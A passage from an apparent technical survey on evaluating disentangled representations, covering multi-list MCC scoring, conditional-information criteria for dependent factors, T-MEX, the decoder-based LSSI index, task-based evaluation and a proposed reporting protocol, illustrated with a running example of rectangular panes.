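Reporting the better score removes the penalty for having learned the "wrong" description. In symbols, if $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of admissible lists and $s(c, F)$ is the score of the codes $c$ against the list $F$, one reports

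$$s_{\max}(c) = \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} s(c, F).$$

The last two rows show a remaining problem. Width and aspect ratio are both sensible quantities, but they come from different lists, and they score lower than the codes in the bottom row, which are unnamed blends such as 0.92 times log width plus 0.38 times log height. Adding width and aspect ratio as a third list would bring in the problems that MCC has with correlated factors, because the two have a correlation of −0.71.

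Accepting more lists also makes the test easier. With width and height as the only list, the worst rotation of the axes scores 0.71. With $k$ lists at evenly spaced angles, the worst rotation scores $\cos(45°/k)$, which is 0.92 for two lists, 0.97 for three and 0.997 for ten. If every invertible map of the factors is accepted, the output of any lossless encoder is itself one of the lists. Every lossless representation then scores 1, so the score does not measure disentanglement.

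So the set of lists has to be short, and someone has to give a reason for including each list before seeing the scores. One such reason is that a glazier cuts panes by width and height. The report should include each list's score as well as the maximum, because the glazier can't tell from the maximum alone which list the encoder matched. The same approach would work with the symmetry-based score for the grid world, computed once for each admissible decomposition. So far, only arithmetic supports this approach, and it would take experiments with trained models to show whether people can agree on a short set of lists for anything more complicated than a rectangle.

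### Factors that depend on one another

Wide panes tend to be tall, so a score that compares one code and one factor at a time can't distinguish a width code that has mixed in height from one that predicts height only through this correlation. The solution is to measure how much the code reveals about height *once the width is known*. A pure width code adds no information, while an area code determines the height exactly.

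*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* builds a definition on this idea. Its example is fruit: a code for the shape of a banana inevitably carries information about the colour yellow. Let $x$ be the observation, $z_i$ a factor and $c_j$ the code meant for it. The code should be

- *minimal*, $I(c_j; x \mid z_i) = 0$: once the factor is known, the code says nothing else about the observation;
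- *sufficient*, $I(z_i; x \mid c_j) = 0$: once the code is known, the observation says nothing more about the factor.

Minimality implies that, beyond its own factor, the code carries no information about the other factors or about *nuisances*, such as shadows, that nobody listed. Sufficiency is equivalent to two conditions: the representation as a whole contains everything about the factor, and the other codes add nothing about it to what $c_j$ already contains. The paper then treats minimality and sufficiency as equivalent to these separate properties together, but its theorem shows only that minimality implies the first two properties, not the converse. Suppose a code contains its own factor plus one extra bit, which records whether another factor and a nuisance agree. If both are fair coin flips, the extra bit carries no information about either one alone, so the code passes both separate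 checks even though it is not minimal. The paper mentions such joint effects as a reason to measure minimality directly, which seems right.

T-MEX, from *The third pillar of causal analysis*, uses a similar idea to count mistakes. The researcher first states which factors each code should depend on, for instance based on a theorem that guarantees the pattern. A statistical test then checks whether each code is still related to each factor when all the other factors are held fixed. The score is the number of code-factor pairs where the test result differs from the stated pattern, so 0 is best. The pattern may let one code depend on several factors, so T-MEX is easy to adapt to weaker claims.

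In a simulation with three related factors, the code was meant to capture only the first. The table gives averages over 50 data sets of 4,096 samples each.

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for factor 1 | R² for factor 2 | R² for factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Well trained, then mixed on purpose | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

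The well-trained code predicts factors 2 and 3 better than the code that contains them, because the factors are related. R² is therefore unreliable here, while T-MEX ranks the three encoders correctly. Even a perfect encoder would not average exactly 0, because the test wrongly reports a relation in up to 5% of cases. With two relations that should be absent, that allows up to 0.1 mistakes on average.

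A count penalizes a trace of a second factor as much as a thorough mixture, and a sensitive test with enough data will detect the trace. The score also depends on the choice of test, and computing it requires samples of the true factors.

T-MEX can handle factors that are statistically dependent, but not factors tied together by exact laws, as in the resistor. Given the resistance, current and voltage, the temperature is fixed, so no test can find a relation between it and any code. The same is true of the other three quantities. With an ideal test, T-MEX therefore counts 4 mistakes both for an encoder that outputs all four quantities perfectly and for one that outputs noise. The score works again if only temperature and current are on the list of factors. This problem is probably part of the reason Joshi and colleagues rated T-MEX poorly on redundant factors.

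### Scores without labels

Nobody has the true values of any list of factors for photographs or the activations of a language model. The unsupervised disentanglement ranking by Duan and colleagues therefore relies on agreement between training runs.

Runs can agree because they share a bias, and agreement can also look high when the runs have nothing in common but the data. Suppose each run on the Gaussian rectangles picks its axes at random and one measures agreement by MCC. Two such runs agree to 0.90 on average, because MCC always looks for the best pairing and the nearest axes are never more than 45° away. An agreement of 0.90 sounds like strong evidence, but here it is what chance produces. (With more codes, the chance level is lower.)

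*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) proposes a *latent space separation index* based on the decoder instead.

1. Vary one code at a time and record how much each feature of the output, such as a pixel or a column of a table, changes. This gives a variance $A_{ki}$ for code $k$ and feature $i$.
2. Repeat this for several training runs, match up their codes and average the results.
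3. Measure how little the codes overlap in the features they affect:

$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2 \, \frac{\sum_{k<j} \sum_i |A_{ki} - A_{ji}|}{\sum_{k<j} \sum_i (A_{ki} + A_{ji})}.$$

The correction $c_1$ is the share of features that respond strongly to at least one code, and $c_2$ is low if one or two codes account for nearly all the effect on the features. The index is 1 if each code in use has its own set of features and 0 if all the codes affect the same features equally.

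The index measures separation in the *recorded* features. Suppose one gauge reports log width and another reports log height. Codes for width and height each change one reading, so the index is 1. Codes for area and aspect ratio each change both readings by the same amount, so the index is 0. If the gauges report log area and log aspect ratio instead, the two results swap, although the panes are the same. A similar problem arises with pictures, because the colour, size and position of a disc all change largely the same pixels. An encoder with one code for each would get a low index, while an encoder with one code for the left half of the picture and one for the right half could get a high one.

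Lang and colleagues expect lower scores for real data than for simulated data, and the published scores fit this. The best score among six VAE methods was about 0.9 on tables simulated from a few hidden factors, 0.18 on handwritten digits, and 0.12 on the celebrity photographs of CelebA. Lang and colleagues also point out that one gene can take part in several biological processes. A low score for gene activity may therefore reflect the biology rather than a fault in the codes.

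Lang and colleagues describe the index as a non-causal proxy and report that it rises and falls consistently with two scores that use labels. Their results are less consistent than that. On the smaller simulated data set, β-VAE had the lowest index of the six methods but the third-highest FactorVAE score. DIP-VAE-I had the third-highest index but the lowest BetaVAE score, and it shared the second-lowest FactorVAE score. On the larger data set, most methods were at or near the maximum on both label-based scores, so there was little to compare.

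### Judging by use

On this view, a representation is good if it helps with a stated task, such as telling a glazier which panes fit a frame. Usefulness for that task replaces the answer key, so the evaluation does not require a theory of canonical factors.

Whether disentanglement helps depends on both the task and the classifier. Suppose the task is to sort the Gaussian panes into those above and below the median width. With a width code, a single threshold sorts every pane correctly. With codes for log area and log aspect ratio, the best single threshold on either code sorts 75% correctly. If the task is to sort by area instead, the two encoders' results swap. But given enough examples, a linear classifier that uses both codes reaches 100% accuracy with either encoder.

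The most striking evidence that separation can matter comes from *The third pillar of causal analysis*, which used videos of groups of three ants from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how much the ants groom. A network labels each frame as grooming or not, and the researchers compare the treated and untreated groups. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well this works. Suppose ants in both groups groom half the time, and the network mislabels 10% of the frames in each group. If all its errors are false alarms in the treated group and misses in the untreated group, the measured grooming rates are 60% and 40%, a large effect where none exists. If false alarms and misses are equally common within each group, the measured rates are correctly the same.

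T-MEX detects this problem by checking whether the label still depends on the treatment once the true behaviour is known. Of its 2,400 models, the study compared those with an accuracy above 80%. Models with a T-MEX of 0 had clearly less biased estimates on average than models with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). The comparison used real data and addressed a real scientific question, but the separation involved only one label and one treatment rather than many factors.

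Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about image and speech models in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*. Researchers usually train a small classifier on a model's codes and report its accuracy. Plachouras and colleagues add tests of whether the codes stay the same when the input changes, whether they change predictably, and whether different factors stay separate. Models with similar task performance could differ substantially on these tests. Accuracy on a few tasks therefore doesn't show how a representation will behave on the next one, which is the main weakness of judging a representation by its task performance.

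Several experiments, however, have found that disentanglement scores are only weakly related to performance on later tasks. Eastwood and colleagues took 30 representations of MPI3D from autoencoders and VAEs and tested each on 14 tasks. Seven tasks were to predict a weighted sum of all the factors, and seven were to decide whether a single factor was above its median. With linear predictors, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with average performance, while disentanglement and completeness correlated with it much more weakly. Eastwood and colleagues also cite a similar result for disentanglement in reinforcement learning by Träuble and colleagues (2022). The 2020 study of 14,000 models had also found that more disentangled representations did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed.

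These results are less damaging than they look. A linear predictor can undo any linear mixture, so lining up the codes with the factors helps it little. The high correlation for explicitness also partly follows from how the score is defined, because it measures how easily the factors can be predicted and the tasks were simple functions of those factors. The correlation was 0.88 with random forests. But on this evidence, any benefit for later tasks is at best limited to some tasks and tools.

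Another popular test is whether a model can handle new combinations of factors. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* mentions experiments by Montero and colleagues (2020 and 2022), who left some combinations out of the training data and then asked models to reconstruct them. What counts as a new combination depends on the list of factors. If the training data contain wide panes and tall panes but none that are both, a pane that is both combines two familiar values for the glazier, but for the poster buyer it is larger than anything in the training data. The same test therefore measures recombination under the glazier's description and extrapolation under the poster buyer's.

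Controlled editing has the same dependence. Increasing the area code makes the pane larger but keeps its shape, while making the pane wider at the same height requires changing both codes.

The task a representation is used for can also determine which transformations are acceptable. Researchers studying a treatment often need to adjust for background variables that affect both the treatment and the outcome. As *The third pillar of causal analysis* explains, an encoder may mix these variables with one another as long as the mixture is invertible and the adjustment method can handle it. Codes that score 0 on DCI-D could therefore be acceptable for this purpose. If the outcome is hidden, even a nonlinear change of scale can distort the estimated effect, so researchers might have to reject codes that score 1.

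### A reporting protocol

These points suggest a short list of items to publish with any disentanglement score. Two of them, the random baseline and the check for dependent factors, come from Joshi and colleagues' checklist.

1. Name the intended use, and the one or more lists of factors that suit it, before computing any score. Say whether the listed factors are correlated or determine one another.
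2. State the class of transformations that counts as success, and choose the alignment score to match. If the factors are correlated, use a test that holds the other factors fixed.
3. Report separately how much information the codes contain about the factors, with the type of predictor and the numbers of codes and samples.
4. Give the alignment score for every admitted list, not just the best one.
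5. Compute the same scores for random codes of the same size and for a deliberately mixed version of the factors.
6. For trained models, give the spread over random seeds, and say whether anyone used labels to pick the model.
7. Test the intended use directly.

For example, an encoder outputs log area and log aspect ratio and is evaluated on 1,000 Gaussian panes. A glazier and a poster shop each want to use it to sort panes with a single threshold, the glazier by width and the shop by area. Each code should therefore match one factor up to order and scale, so MCC is the right score. The factors in each list are independent. No training took place, so item 6 does not apply.

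| | Width and height | Area and aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Information (R², linear predictor) | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment (MCC) | 0.71 | 1 |
| MCC of random codes | about 0.03 | about 0.03 |
| MCC of axes turned by 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correct after one threshold, sorting by the first factor | 75% | 100% |

The fourth row shows that 0.92 is not a good score here, since codes that match neither list also reach it. The poster shop can use the encoder as it is. The glazier can use it after adding one line of code, which computes the log width by subtracting the log aspect ratio from the log area and halving the result.
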